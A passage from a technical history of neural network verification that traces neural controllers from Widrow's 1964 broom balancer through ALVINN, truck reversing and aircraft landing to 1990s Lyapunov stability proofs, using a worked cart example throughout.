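# Early neural network controllers and the origin of neural network verification

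## What a neural network controller is and what can be proved about it

Neural network verification means proving that a trained neural network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set. The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, so the proof has to cover inputs that nobody will ever run. Interest in such proofs is strongest where a wrong output can injure people, as in aircraft, cars and surgical robots.

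*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual account of the field's origin, which is that verification "started with neural networks deployed as controllers in autonomous systems" and researchers later generalised it to "data-dependent" properties such as robustness. It cites two works as the starting point. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010) replaced a network with a simpler set of linear constraints and checked those. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver and tried it on networks that advise aircraft how to avoid each other.

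Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, instead date the first attempts to the early 2000s, citing work by Zakrzewski in 2001 and by Pullum and colleagues in 2007, and give avionics as the main motive. The two accounts differ partly over what counts as verification. Leofante and colleagues agree that the 2010 paper was the first to verify networks automatically. They describe Zakrzewski's method as analytical, meaning that it gave a mathematical way to check a network's accuracy but no algorithm that a computer could run to do so. Both accounts start long after engineers first put neural networks in control systems, which Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, dates to the 1960s. The early papers provide enough evidence to decide between the two accounts, since they record which networks were studied, what the networks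 were for and what was proved about them.

### The network, the plant and the loop

A neural network is a function built out of many simple steps. In a feedforward network, numbers enter at an input layer, pass through one or more hidden layers and leave at an output layer, without ever flowing back. Each hidden node multiplies the values of the previous layer by its weights, adds a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through an activation function. For a whole hidden layer at once this reads

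Vᵢ = σ(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ),

where Vᵢ lists the values in layer i, Wᵢ holds the weights, Bᵢ the biases, and σ is the activation function. Training consists of adjusting the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples.

Older networks mostly used smooth activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which maps any number into the range between −1 and 1. Many modern ones use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) defines to mean that its inputs fall into separate regions and its output follows a linear formula on each. Programs that use linear arithmetic to prove properties of a network can therefore work with ReLU directly, but they must first put bounds around the tanh curve.

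A neural network controller is a network that reads the state of a physical system and outputs a command for it, or an advisory to whoever is steering. Control engineers call the physical system the plant. If x is the state now, u the command and x′ the state one time step later, the plant is a function h with x′ = h(x, u). The controller is a network f with u = f(x). Together they form the closed loop,

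x′ = h(x, f(x)),

in which each acts on the other over and over: the command changes the state, and the new state determines the next command.

The smallest useful case is a cart on a track. Let x be its distance in metres from a mark, negative if the cart is to the left, and let each command simply shift it, so that x′ = x + u. The controller has one input, two hidden ReLU nodes and one output:

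u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x).

When x is positive, the second ReLU is zero and u = −x/2. When x is negative, the first ReLU is zero, the second equals −x, and again u = −x/2. The output is therefore always a command for the cart to move half the remaining distance to the mark.

This network is pre-trained, meaning that engineers fix its weights before use. An online-learning network keeps changing its weights during operation. A proof about one set of weights no longer applies once they change, so a proof about an online-learning network must also cover the learning rule.

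### Output bounds, trajectories and stability

The simplest claim concerns the network alone. An input-output property has the form

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)),

where the precondition P picks out a set of inputs and the postcondition Q a set of acceptable outputs. Albarghouthi's example for a robot is that, for any state with an obstacle to the right, the network must not choose "right". An input that satisfies P and whose output breaks Q is a counterexample. Automated tools commonly turn the question round and look for one. They may hand the search to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical combination of arithmetic constraints can be satisfied. If no input satisfies both P and the negation of Q, the property holds.

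Suppose the cart's motor can shift it by at most half a metre per step. The property to prove is then that |u| ≤ 0.5 whenever −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. On that interval, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie between 0 and 1. The first term of the controller therefore lies between −0.5 and 0, the second between 0 and 0.5, and their sum between −0.5 and 0.5. This proves the property without using the plant.

A closed-loop property concerns the path that network and plant trace out together. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, define safety for such a system by two conditions, here in slightly simplified form. Let I be the set of starting states, A the unsafe states, G the goal and T the number of steps:

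avoid: for all x(0) in I and all t ≤ T, x(t) is not in A;
reach: for all x(0) in I there is some t ≤ T with x(t) in G.

For the cart, substituting the controller into the plant gives x′ = x − x/2 = x/2. The distance halves at each step, so x(t) = x(0)/2ᵗ. A cart that starts within a metre of the mark stays within a metre of it, and after four steps it is within 0.0625 metres. The reachable set, which contains all the states that can arise from the given starting points, is [−0.5, 0.5] after one step and [−0.25, 0.25] after two.

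This argument depends on the model of the plant, but the bound on the command does not. Akinwande and colleagues allow for a disturbance at every step. If a gust can push the cart by up to 0.1 metres each time, then x′ = x/2 + e with |e| ≤ 0.1, and the cart may never settle on the mark. One can prove only that it approaches a band extending 0.2 metres on either side of the mark.

Stability is the claim that the closed loop stays near a desired state, or returns to it, after a disturbance has knocked it away. The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity V that is zero at the desired state x\* and positive elsewhere. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial for control engineers, give the condition for a system in discrete time:

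V(h(x, f(x))) < V(x) for all x ≠ x\*.

V(x) = x² works for the cart. One step takes V from x² to x²/4, which is smaller for every x except zero. The state must also stay in the region where the inequality was checked, and it does, because the loop maps [−1, 1] into [−0.5, 0.5].

The Lyapunov condition is an inequality over a set of inputs, so a tool for input-output properties can check it once the controller, plant and V are composed into one large function. Li and colleagues build their tutorial on this reduction. The annual competition for verification tools now includes such problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists a benchmark of 80 stability questions about a neural controller for a quadrotor, in which a second small network represents the aircraft's dynamics.

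Without that composition, a fact about the network's outputs implies very little about the loop. If we flip the signs in the cart's controller, so that u = x/2, the same proof still establishes the output bound, but now x′ = 1.5x and the cart moves away from the mark. Stability doesn't imply an output bound either, since the original controller is stable but violates |u| ≤ 0.4 at x = 1.

Even with the right controller, an analysis that ignores how the command depends on the state gives bounds too loose to be useful. Suppose the analysis keeps only the fact that the network's output u lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. Then x + u could be anything in [−1.5, 1.5]. This interval is an over-approximation, a set that contains every real behaviour and perhaps more. Repeating the step from the larger interval gives [−2.25, 2.25], and after ten steps the computed interval extends more than 57 metres each way,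 while the true distance is below a millimetre. Everett identifies this compounding as a basic difficulty of closed-loop analysis, because any slack in the bounds on one output feeds into the next input.

### Requirements from the task and requirements from data

The cart's requirements are domain-specific properties, meaning that they came from knowing what the numbers mean. Another could be that the command must point left whenever the cart is right of the mark (x > 0 ⇒ u < 0). Cordeiro and colleagues give an example for the aircraft networks. If the intruder is straight ahead and coming closer, the network must not advise "clear of conflict", which lets the aircraft hold its course.

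Many networks do tasks for which nobody can write such a rule. As Albarghouthi points out, there is no mathematical definition of correctly recognising a cat, and the absence of one is the reason for training a network in the first place. What one does have is a collection of pictures with labels. Local robustness makes a requirement out of them. For a given data point x̂ and small numbers ε and δ,

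for all x: ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ.

Inputs within a distance ε of a given data point must get nearly the same output. For a classifier, they must usually get the same class. This property is data-dependent because it can't be stated without the data point.

Robustness is logically another input-output property, where the precondition P is a small ball around x̂ and the postcondition Q is a small ball around f(x̂). A solver can treat the precondition the same way whether it came from an aircraft engineer or from a photograph. Katz and colleagues proved both kinds of property about the same aircraft networks. The step from controllers to robustness in the usual account therefore changed what people wanted to prove, but did not in itself require a new kind of mathematics.

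The two kinds do differ in how useful they are to a user and in which inputs they cover. A controller that always outputs u = 0 is perfectly robust around every data point, but it never moves the cart. The cart's output bound holds on the whole interval, whereas a robustness result covers only the neighbourhood of one point. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that specifications for image networks commonly approximate the inputs that will occur in practice by small regions around the items in the training set, because no precise description of those inputs exists. A proof of such a specification does not cover inputs between the regions.

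### Why testing is not enough, and what a verifier guarantees

Suppose an engineer tests the cart's controller at 21 positions, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and finds |u| ≤ 0.5 each time. Now add three ReLU nodes to the network, contributing

100 × [ReLU(x − 0.34) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.35) + ReLU(x − 0.36)].

This term is zero everywhere except between 0.34 and 0.36, where it rises to a spike of height 1. All 21 tests give the same results as before, but at x = 0.35 the command is 0.825 and the cart jumps to 1.175 metres. A finer grid would catch this spike, but a narrower spike could still fall between its points, so a controller can pass any finite number of tests and still fail somewhere else.

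Tests can support a proof if we know more about the function, such as a Lipschitz constant L, which bounds how fast the output can change as the input changes: |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y|. The original controller has L = 0.5. Every position in the interval lies within 0.05 of a tested one, so every command lies within 0.025 of a tested command, and the 21 tests prove |u| ≤ 0.525 throughout. For the network with the spike, the smallest valid constant is 100.5, and the same calculation gives a useless bound above 5. The hard part of this method is finding a valid constant small enough to give a useful bound.

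Earlier certification work on the aircraft collision avoidance system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues judged this insufficient for the neural version, because simulation could not show that a continuous network has no faulty behaviour between the simulated cases. Simulation is still useful in verification and validation (V&V), the wider engineering process of checking that software meets its requirements and suits its purpose. Proof is also a V&V technique, but it cannot establish whether a requirement was the right one to set.

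A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether a property holds. The interval calculation above is sound but incomplete. The cart is always within 0.5 metres after one step, but the calculation shows only that the distance is at most 1.5 metres, so it leaves this true property unproved.

Splitting into cases fixes this. The controller is exactly −x/2 and the next state exactly x/2 both for x ≥ 0 and for x ≤ 0, so the bound of 0.5 follows in each case. Complete methods for ReLU networks rely on such splits, but each ReLU can be on or off, so n ReLUs give up to 2ⁿ cases. Each of the aircraft networks has 300 ReLUs, which allows more than 10⁹⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no method is likely to avoid this growth in the worst case, although good ones avoid most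 of the splits in practice.

Some tools give up soundness. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes and reports that a property holds if the extremes it found are acceptable. Its author describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

Even well-regarded tools can prove properties that the deployed network violates, because most proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed program rounds every result to a fixed number of digits. Jia and Rinard, cited by Cordeiro and colleagues, devised a search for inputs on which the rounded network breaks a property already proved for the ideal one. Katz and colleagues ran their solver in rounded arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that their checks on the accumulated error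 did not guarantee soundness. The problem persists in 2026. Ladner and colleagues report that under that year's competition rules, a counterexample whose output breaks the property only when an error of up to 0.0001 is allowed earns full points but cannot overturn another tool's proof.

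## The first neural network controllers, 1964 to 1994

The engineers who first put neural networks in control loops had no verification tools, and nearly all of them offered simulated runs or a working machine as evidence of reliability. They turned to networks because the standard methods suit linear plants, in which doubling the command doubles its effect. *Neural Networks for Self-Learning Control Systems* (Nguyen and Widrow, 1990) describes the usual way of extending those methods to nonlinear plants. The engineer picks several operating points, fits a linear model of the plant near each one and designs a controller from the models, which takes a great deal of work when the plant is strongly nonlinear. The paper's example is a truck reversing with a trailer, where the angle between the two can be large. A linear model replaces sin θ with θ, an error of about 0.1% at 5 degrees and 57%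 at 90 degrees.

*Neural Networks in Control Systems* (Antsaklis, 1990), the introduction to a special issue of a control engineering magazine, described a wider need to control increasingly complex plants under stricter requirements and with less advance knowledge of the plant. A network that learned from examples could potentially serve as a nonlinear controller, so engineers would not have to derive one by hand. The main designs differed in where the training signal came from.

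### Copying a teacher

The oldest method was to train the network to imitate a controller that already worked. Widrow and Smith took this route in *Pattern-Recognizing Control Systems*, which Stanford University's *Publications of Bernard Widrow* dates to 1964. Their task was to keep a broom upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The controller used the Adaline, or adaptive linear threshold element, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs,

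s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ,

and outputs +1 if s is positive and −1 if it is negative. Each sign stands for a push in one direction. A teacher supplies the correct push d for each example, and the training rule then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + 2μ(d − s)xᵢ,

where the designer chooses the step size μ.

Widrow explained the reasoning in *Pattern Recognition and Adaptive Control*, also from 1964. If the engineer represents the state of the plant as a pattern, learning to make control decisions is the same task as learning to classify patterns. The broom balancer was both a controller and a classifier, although the usual account of verification puts controllers first and classifiers later.

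The equivalence is less helpful when the network has to learn while controlling a system. Gaines and Quarmby (1968), in *The convergence of adaptive pattern classifiers in control systems*, pointed out that convergence is fairly simple to analyse when an adaptive threshold element only recognises patterns, but far harder when it sits in a control loop. In a loop, the element must learn how its environment behaves while controlling it, and the feedback rates overall performance without giving the right answer for each decision.

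Interest in neural networks then lapsed until the 1980s. Antsaklis attributed the lapse to the well-publicised shortcomings of single-layer networks, and the revival to better hardware, new kinds of network and new training methods such as back-propagation. Back-propagation works backwards from the error at the output to find how each weight in each layer should change.

Even so, Tolat and Widrow needed only one Adaline in 1988 to balance a simulated pole from crude pictures. According to course slides from Harvey Mudd College, the input was a pair of 5 by 11 pixel images, taken 100 milliseconds apart so that the network could detect movement. This gave 110 inputs, each with one weight. The training set held 4,225 image pairs, each labelled with the teacher's push. After 1,000 training cycles the error was 3.4%, and in simulation the pole stayed up. The error rate alone could not have shown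 that it would, because one wrong push may do no harm if the next corrects it, while a few wrong pushes in a rare state could drop the pole. The training pairs also covered only a fraction of the possible states.

Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) used the same method to steer the Navlab, a van that Carnegie Mellon University had fitted with a video camera, a laser range finder and computers. The network had 1,217 inputs: 960 for video, 256 for range readings, and one to indicate whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. The inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 46 outputs. Forty-five outputs represented steering curvatures from sharp left to sharp right, and the van followed the curvature with the most active output. The last output passed the road's relative brightness back to the input.

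The teacher in this case was a program that drew 1,200 artificial road images and computed the correct curvature for each, which was the one that would bring the van to the centre of the road 7 metres ahead. After 40 passes through these images, the network came within two units of the correct curvature on about 90% of new artificial images. It then drove the real van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second, in sunny autumn weather. A conventional program had driven the same course with similar accuracy at twice the speed, but it ran on a faster computer and had taken many months to develop, while the network took half an hour to train.

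Pomerleau wrote that definitive conclusions would need more extensive testing. He also reported that at a fork in the road the network could favour both branches, and its steering command often swung back and forth between them.

Later versions learned from a human driver. In *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, Pomerleau described a network with 960 inputs, 4 hidden units and 30 outputs that learned to handle a new situation in under five minutes and drove at up to 55 miles per hour. A good driver stays in the middle of the road and so never shows the network how to get back there. Pomerleau therefore shifted and rotated each camera image in software, so that the van appeared to be off centre, and computed the steering arc that would correct it. Suppose that the van, driving straight ahead for a distance l, would end up a distance d from the target point. The arc that reaches the target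 has radius

r = (l² + d²) / 2d.

Shifting an image leaves a blank strip at one edge. The first method filled the strip by smearing nearby pixels sideways, and the length of the smear was closely related to the correct steering direction. The network learned to steer by the smear, then drove poorly on real roads, where there was no smear. Filling the strip more realistically reduced the average steering error on 100 test images from 3.5 units to 2.2.

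A proof probably could not have ruled out this failure. An engineer can say that the van should steer left when it is right of centre, but cannot express "right of centre" as a condition on 960 pixel values. ALVINN was strictly a controller, but its precise requirements depended on data, like those of an image classifier.

### Learning from failure

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, returned to the problem of balancing a pole on a cart, this time without a teacher. Their controller received a training signal only when the pole fell past a critical angle or the cart hit the end of its track. By then the controller had pushed the cart many times, and the signal did not indicate which pushes had caused the failure.

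They used two adaptive elements. One chose the pushes. The other, the critic, learned to predict how much failure lay ahead. If p(x) is the critic's prediction in state x, the signal that trains both elements after a move to state x′ is

r̂ = r + γp(x′) − p(x),

where r is −1 on failure and 0 otherwise, and γ is a number slightly below 1. Suppose γ = 0.95 and a push takes the pole from a state with prediction −0.8 to one with −0.3. Then r̂ = 0.515, and the controller becomes more likely to repeat that push in that state, although nothing has yet succeeded or failed.

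Barto and colleagues worked in simulation. They were interested in pole balancing mainly as a learning problem, and argued that an element inside a larger network faces a learning problem at least as difficult. Jervis and Fallside (1992), in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, tried the controller on a real pendulum, which as far as they knew nobody had done before, and found that it improved with practice.

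The method later became known as reinforcement learning. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) recommended it as a simple and direct approach to the adaptive optimal control of nonlinear systems. They could cite a proof of what one version, Q-learning, can eventually learn in Markov decision problems. In these problems the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the proof holds even if the learner does not know the probabilities of the possible next states. The proof does not limit what the controller does while it is learning. A controller that learns from failures has to fail during training, which is acceptable for a controller balancing a pole but largely confines the training of an aircraft controller to simulators.

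### Passing errors through a model of the plant

A third group of designs used knowledge of the plant. The most direct method was to learn the plant's inverse by recording which command produced which change of state, then training a network to output the command for a desired change. For the cart in the previous section, with x′ = x + u, the inverse is u = x′ − x. *Neural Networks for Flight Control* (1995), a survey by Jorgensen of NASA's Ames Research Center, warned that this method can learn a wrong inverse when several commands have the same effect. If x′ = u², both 2 and −2 lead to 4. A network that sees both equally often and minimises its squared error will output their average, 0, which leads to 0 instead of 4.

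Gomi and Kawato (1993), in *Neural Network Control for a Closed-Loop System Using Feedback-Error-Learning*, extended a scheme in which an ordinary feedback controller runs alongside the network. The controller's output serves as the network's training error, so the network does not learn from recorded pairs. As the network's commands improve, the feedback controller has less to correct and the training signal shrinks.

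Nguyen and Widrow used two networks for their truck. The aim was to reverse to a loading dock from any starting position, without ever driving forwards. At the end of a run one can measure how far the trailer is from where it should be, but to improve the controller one must know how each earlier steering command contributed. For a single step, the chain rule gives

∂J/∂w = (∂J/∂z′) · (∂z′/∂u) · (∂u/∂w),

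where J is the final error, w a weight of the controller, u the steering command and z′ the state that follows it. The middle factor describes how the truck responds to steering. A real truck does not provide this derivative, but a network that imitates the truck does.

They first trained such a network, the emulator, on random steering. It had five inputs (the cab angle, the trailer angle, the trailer's two position coordinates and the steering command), 25 hidden units and four outputs for the next state. The controller also had 25 hidden units, and one output between −1 for hard right and +1 for hard left. Training minimised the average of

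J = α₁(x_dock − x)² + α₂(y_dock − y)² + α₃θ²,

where x and y locate the rear of the trailer, θ is its angle, and the designer picks the α's to set priorities. Back-propagation carried the error through emulator and controller alternately, back to the start of the run.

The controller learned in 16 lessons, which took about 20,000 simulated runs. The truck started about half a truck length from the dock in the first lesson and up to two truck lengths away, at harder angles, in the last. Near the end of the last lesson, the root-mean-square error was about 3% of a truck length in sideways position and 7 degrees in trailer angle. Nguyen and Widrow then fixed the weights and tried a variety of starting positions. They reported success in every case where the truck started far enough from the dock, including at angles that had not occurred in training.

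They did not define "enough distance" or give the number of trials. The controller had fixed weights, so it was the kind of network that later tools can analyse, but a proof would have needed an exact set of starting states. They listed "proof of robustness of the control scheme" and a comparison with a controller derived by analysis as future work. The 2026 quadrotor benchmark pairs two networks in the same way.

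Other researchers adopted the truck as a standard test. Jenkins and Yuhas (1993), in *A simplified neural network solution through problem decomposition*, found a simpler network for it by splitting the task into parts. *Controlling a truck with an adaptive critic temporal difference CMAC design* reports training a CMAC, a network that works much like a look-up table, to make the truck follow a fixed straight line. The training was done online on an ordinary PC.

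Aircraft landing became a second shared test when Jorgensen and Schley published it as a benchmark in 1990. In *Neural Networks Structured for Control Application to Aircraft Landing*, Schley, Chauvin and colleagues worked on the last two phases of landing. The aircraft descends in a straight line to about 45 feet, then levels out along a curve called the flare. It responds more sharply during the flare, so a single linear controller does not suit both phases. Schley and colleagues used two linear controllers, each weighting the error in altitude, the error in its rate of change and the error accumulated so far. A switch blended one controller into the other according to altitude.

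They had equations for the aircraft, so they could pass errors back through those and needed no emulator. Training the controller on tracking error alone can make the aircraft oscillate. To discourage this, they added a stability requirement in the form of another network, the "damping judge", which they trained on samples to tell good damping from bad. They penalised the controller when the judge's output passed a threshold.

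Schley and colleagues tested the controller on 1,000 simulated landings in each of several winds. The average touchdown point moved from 1,030 feet along the runway axis in a tailwind of 10 feet per second to 1,400 feet in a headwind of 40 feet per second, and the standard deviation grew from 11 feet to 54. They had written the requirement as allowed ranges for position, sink rate and pitch angle at touchdown, which is close to how a modern verification tool would state a closed-loop property. But averages and standard deviations don't show whether any single landing fell outside those ranges. A proof covering every landing would also have needed a limit on the gusts, because the wind model used Gaussian noise, which is unbounded.

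### Damaged aircraft and the 1994 workshop

An aircraft that loses part of a wing responds differently to its controls, so a controller trained on the intact aircraft may no longer work. This was a main reason NASA wanted networks that learn during operation. Jorgensen's survey covers work on an F-15 fighter that was to adapt to damage, and on an airliner that had lost all its hydraulics and could steer only with its engines. NASA had shown in 1993 that conventional control laws could land an aircraft by throttle alone. The Ames group wanted a network to identify how the damaged aircraft behaved so that the control laws could change to match. Another of its networks, used only to model an aircraft and not to control it, predicted wind tunnel test results with an error well under 1% from about 40% less data.

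In August 1994 Ames hosted a workshop on the subject, and Werbos (1994) assessed the papers in *Neural Networks for Flight Control*. He worked at the National Science Foundation, which had funded some of the companies involved, and he wanted NASA to start a major programme. Even so, he noted that all but one of the most advanced designs had succeeded only in simulation.

Several of these designs extended the 1983 scheme by adding a model of the plant to the controller and critic. Wunsch and Prokhorov reported that conventional controllers and the design without a model failed every time on a harder version of the landing problem. The design with a model succeeded 80% of the time, by what Werbos called a loose definition of success. Santiago did much better on the same problem with a more advanced design. These results are good evidence that the model helped, although a 20% failure rate is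 far too high for practical use.

James Urnes of McDonnell Douglas presented a two-phase plan for controlling damaged aircraft. In the first phase, a network would read the sensors and estimate the parameters of a linear model of the aircraft for a conventional controller to use. A speaker from NASA's Dryden centre expected this to be easier to certify than a controller that learned in flight. Werbos objected that a linear model holds only near the desired attitude and speed, and an aircraft that has just been hit is unlikely to be near either. He proposed training a nonlinear controller offline on a more realistic model. In the second phase, the controller itself would learn. In simulation such a controller readapted to damage within two seconds, but in more recent wind tunnel tests Urnes saw delays of ten seconds to a minute.

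Werbos considered this application a good first test because "the issue of formal stability proofs is obviously not central", since saving even half of the aircraft that would otherwise crash would be a large gain. This argument is reasonable for a controller that takes over only when the pilot has no other option. It does not apply to a learning controller that stays active in an undamaged aircraft, or to one that switches on by mistake, because those flights would have ended safely without it.

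Werbos also criticized some of the simulations. One video showed two aircraft suffering the same fault, and the one with the new controller flew on as if nothing had happened. The simulation had cut off some of the controls but left the drag unchanged, which he found comical as a simulation of battle damage.

### What the engineers found missing

The special issue that Antsaklis introduced in 1990 contained eleven articles, six of which used a network as all or part of the controller. The other five covered plant modelling, sensor failure detection, pattern storage and training methods. Antsaklis left out complete proofs and remarked that the authors took "full responsibility for their claims". He thought that the best uses of networks in control were still undecided and that engineers had to study them with the mathematical rigour of their own discipline.

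In one of the articles, Sanner and Akin used trained networks to control the pitch of an underwater robot. The networks performed in experiments as the simulations had predicted, but a single processor could take too long to compute the command, a problem that a proof about the network alone would not have revealed.

In 1995 Jorgensen listed the gaps more exactly. Lyapunov methods existed for adaptive control of linear plants that do not change over time, but they could be overly restrictive. Adaptive networks on nonlinear plants needed new proofs. It was unclear when the control loop would stay stable if the real plant behaved in ways the model left out. Engineers also lacked guidelines on where networks fail to improve on existing methods. These gaps concern the control loop or learning, and neither Jorgensen nor Antsaklis called for checking a trained network's outputs over a whole set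 of inputs, the problem that the first automated solvers later addressed. Jorgensen's most immediate concern was certification. The US Federal Aviation Administration had no accepted procedure for approving such controllers, and without one he expected their use to remain limited wherever life or property was at risk.

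## Stability proofs for neural control loops, 1990 to 2001

Control theorists were already working on new stability proofs when Jorgensen called for them in 1995. *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory* (Kretchmar, 2000), a dissertation at Colorado State University, reviewed the early attempts. In 1992 Sanner and Slotine used a Lyapunov argument to show that the error of an adaptive neural controller would shrink steadily, given certain assumptions about the plant's nonlinearities. In 1993 Levin and Narendra obtained a guarantee for paths near a fixed point, but the region where it held could be arbitrarily small.

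### Lyapunov's argument for an unknown plant

In continuous time, a Lyapunov function V must decrease along every trajectory of the closed loop. Checking this does not require solving the equations of motion, which a neural network makes intractable. But it does seem to require knowing the plant's dynamics, and engineers often used networks because those dynamics were unknown.

Adaptive control already had a way round this, which was to include the controller's own estimation error in V. Take a plant dx/dt = ax + u, where the number a is unknown. The controller keeps an estimate â and commands u = −âx − kx, with k positive. If ã = a − â is the error in the estimate, then dx/dt = ãx − kx. Now let

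V = ½x² + ½ã².

Since a is constant, ã changes only when â does, and

dV/dt = −kx² + ã(x² − dâ/dt).

The engineer does not know ã but can choose how â changes. Setting dâ/dt = x² makes the bracket zero, which cancels the unknown term and leaves dV/dt = −kx², which is never positive. So x and ã both stay bounded, and a further step shows that x tends to zero, even if the estimate â does not converge to a.

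### Networks that learn while they control

A neural version replaces the single estimate with a network's weights. Lewis, Jagannathan and Yeşildirek (1999), in *Neural Network Control of Robot Manipulators and Nonlinear Systems*, worked this out for robot arms. Let q be the joint angles, q_d the desired angles and e = q_d − q the tracking error. The proof uses a combination of the error and its rate of change,

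r = de/dt + Λe,

where Λ is positive. If r stays small, so does e. The physics of the arm gives

M dr/dt = −V_m r + f(x) + τ_d − τ,

where M is the arm's inertia matrix, V_m describes the forces that arise when several joints move at once, τ is the motor torque, and τ_d is a disturbance no larger than d_B. The function f collects the other forces, such as gravity and friction, and the controller does not know it.

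The simplest network in the book has one layer of adjustable weights. Lewis and colleagues assumed that some ideal weights W would give f(x) = Wᵀφ(x) + ε, where φ is a fixed set of functions and the approximation error ε is smaller than a bound ε_N. The controller uses its current weights Ŵ together with ordinary feedback of gain K, and the weights change continuously:

τ = Ŵᵀφ(x) + Kr,
dŴ/dt = Fφ(x)rᵀ − κF‖r‖Ŵ.

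The matrix F sets the learning speed. The first term of the update serves the same purpose as x² in the example above. The second term, with a small positive κ, pulls the weights towards zero. Without it, disturbances and approximation errors could make the weights drift indefinitely, unless the arm's movements were varied enough to exercise all the weights.

With W̃ = W − Ŵ, the Lyapunov function is

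L = ½ rᵀMr + ½ tr(W̃ᵀF⁻¹W̃),

where the second term is a weighted sum of squared weight errors. If the ideal weights have size at most W_B, then

dL/dt ≤ −‖r‖ [K‖r‖ + κ‖W̃‖(‖W̃‖ − W_B) − ε_N − d_B].

The middle term in the bracket can never be less than −κW_B²/4. So L falls whenever

‖r‖ > (κW_B² / 4 + ε_N + d_B) / K.

L also falls whenever the weight error is large enough. The tracking error and the weights therefore stay bounded, although the tracking error may not go to zero.

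Lewis and colleagues used K = 20, κ = 0.1 and Λ = 5 in their simulations. If, for illustration, W_B is 20 and ε_N and d_B add up to 2, the threshold for r is 0.6, which corresponds to a joint error of 0.12 radians, or about 7 degrees. Doubling K would halve both the threshold and the corresponding joint error.

r can rise above the threshold while L falls, if the weight error shrinks fast enough. The weights start at zero, so in this example the weight error may start at 20. If φ has length 1, the network's torque may then be wrong by 20, and the feedback balances that and the other errors only when r reaches 1.1. Lewis and colleagues called the threshold a practical bound and expected r never to go far above it.

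Such excursions matter because the bound ε_N holds only in a compact (closed and bounded) set of states. If the arm leaves this set, the approximation error could be any size and the argument no longer applies. Lewis and colleagues therefore required a bounded desired path, a small enough initial error and a large enough gain. They also assumed that ε_N and W_B were known. But they called the number of hidden nodes needed for a good approximation an open problem for general two-layer networks, and advised adding nodes in simulation until performance stopped improving. An engineer who follows this advice knows how the error bound depends on the gain, but cannot calculate the bound for a particular arm.

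Networks with two adjustable layers are harder to handle because the first-layer weights are inside the activation function. Lewis and colleagues replaced that function with a linear approximation around the current weights, treated the remainder as a disturbance, and added a term to the controller to counteract it. Plain back-propagation had a guarantee only in an ideal case, which they acknowledged amounted to assuming that f was linear.

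The simulated arm had two one-metre links. A conventional adaptive controller performed badly if its model of the arm left anything out, whereas the network, which had ten hidden nodes in its two-layer version, needed no model. Feedback alone also kept the errors bounded but tracked the path less well. Because the network's weights start at zero, only feedback keeps the arm stable until the network has learned something. The theorem shows that learning will not destroy this stability. It does not establish any input-output property of the network, because the weights need not approach their ideal values.

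Robot arms also suit stability proofs because their equations have a known form and the designer knows which way each motor pushes. In the example with ax + u, the proof would fail if the command might act in reverse, since the feedback −kx could then drive x away from zero. *New Designs for Universal Stability in Classical Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning* points out that no real-time controller with modest computing requirements, neural or conventional, had been proved stable for all controllable linear plants with unknown coefficients.

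### One energy function for many linear systems

The weights of a pre-trained network are known, but its activation functions make stability difficult to prove. Tanaka (1995), in *Stability analysis of neural networks via Lyapunov approach*, observed that a set of linear systems can describe a network's dynamics locally. Tanaka (1996), in *An approach to stability criteria of neural-network control systems*, applied the idea to feedback loops, treating them as linear differential inclusions. Such an inclusion allows the state to change in any way that some mixture of the given linear systems could produce.

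The cart from the earlier example shows how this works. Replace its two ReLU nodes with one tanh node, so that u = −0.5 tanh(x). Since tanh(x) always equals x times some number γ between 0 and 1, the closed loop is

x′ = (1 − 0.5γ)x.

Within a metre of the mark, γ is at least tanh(1), about 0.76, so each step shrinks the distance to between 0.50 and 0.62 of its previous value. The proof uses only the two straight lines that enclose the tanh curve.

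With several state variables, the numbers 0.50 and 0.62 become matrices A₁, …, A_m, and at every step the loop behaves like some weighted average of them. The standard test looks for one symmetric matrix P such that V(x) = xᵀPx is positive for every x except zero, and such that

AᵢᵀPAᵢ − P is negative definite for every i.

Negative definite means that xᵀ(AᵢᵀPAᵢ − P)x is below zero for every nonzero x, so multiplying x by any Aᵢ lowers V. V is convex, so its value at a weighted average of points is at most the weighted average of its values at those points. Multiplying x by any weighted average of the matrices therefore also lowers V.

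It would not be enough to find a separate P for each matrix. Consider

A₁ = [0 2; 0 0] and A₂ = [0 0; 2 0],

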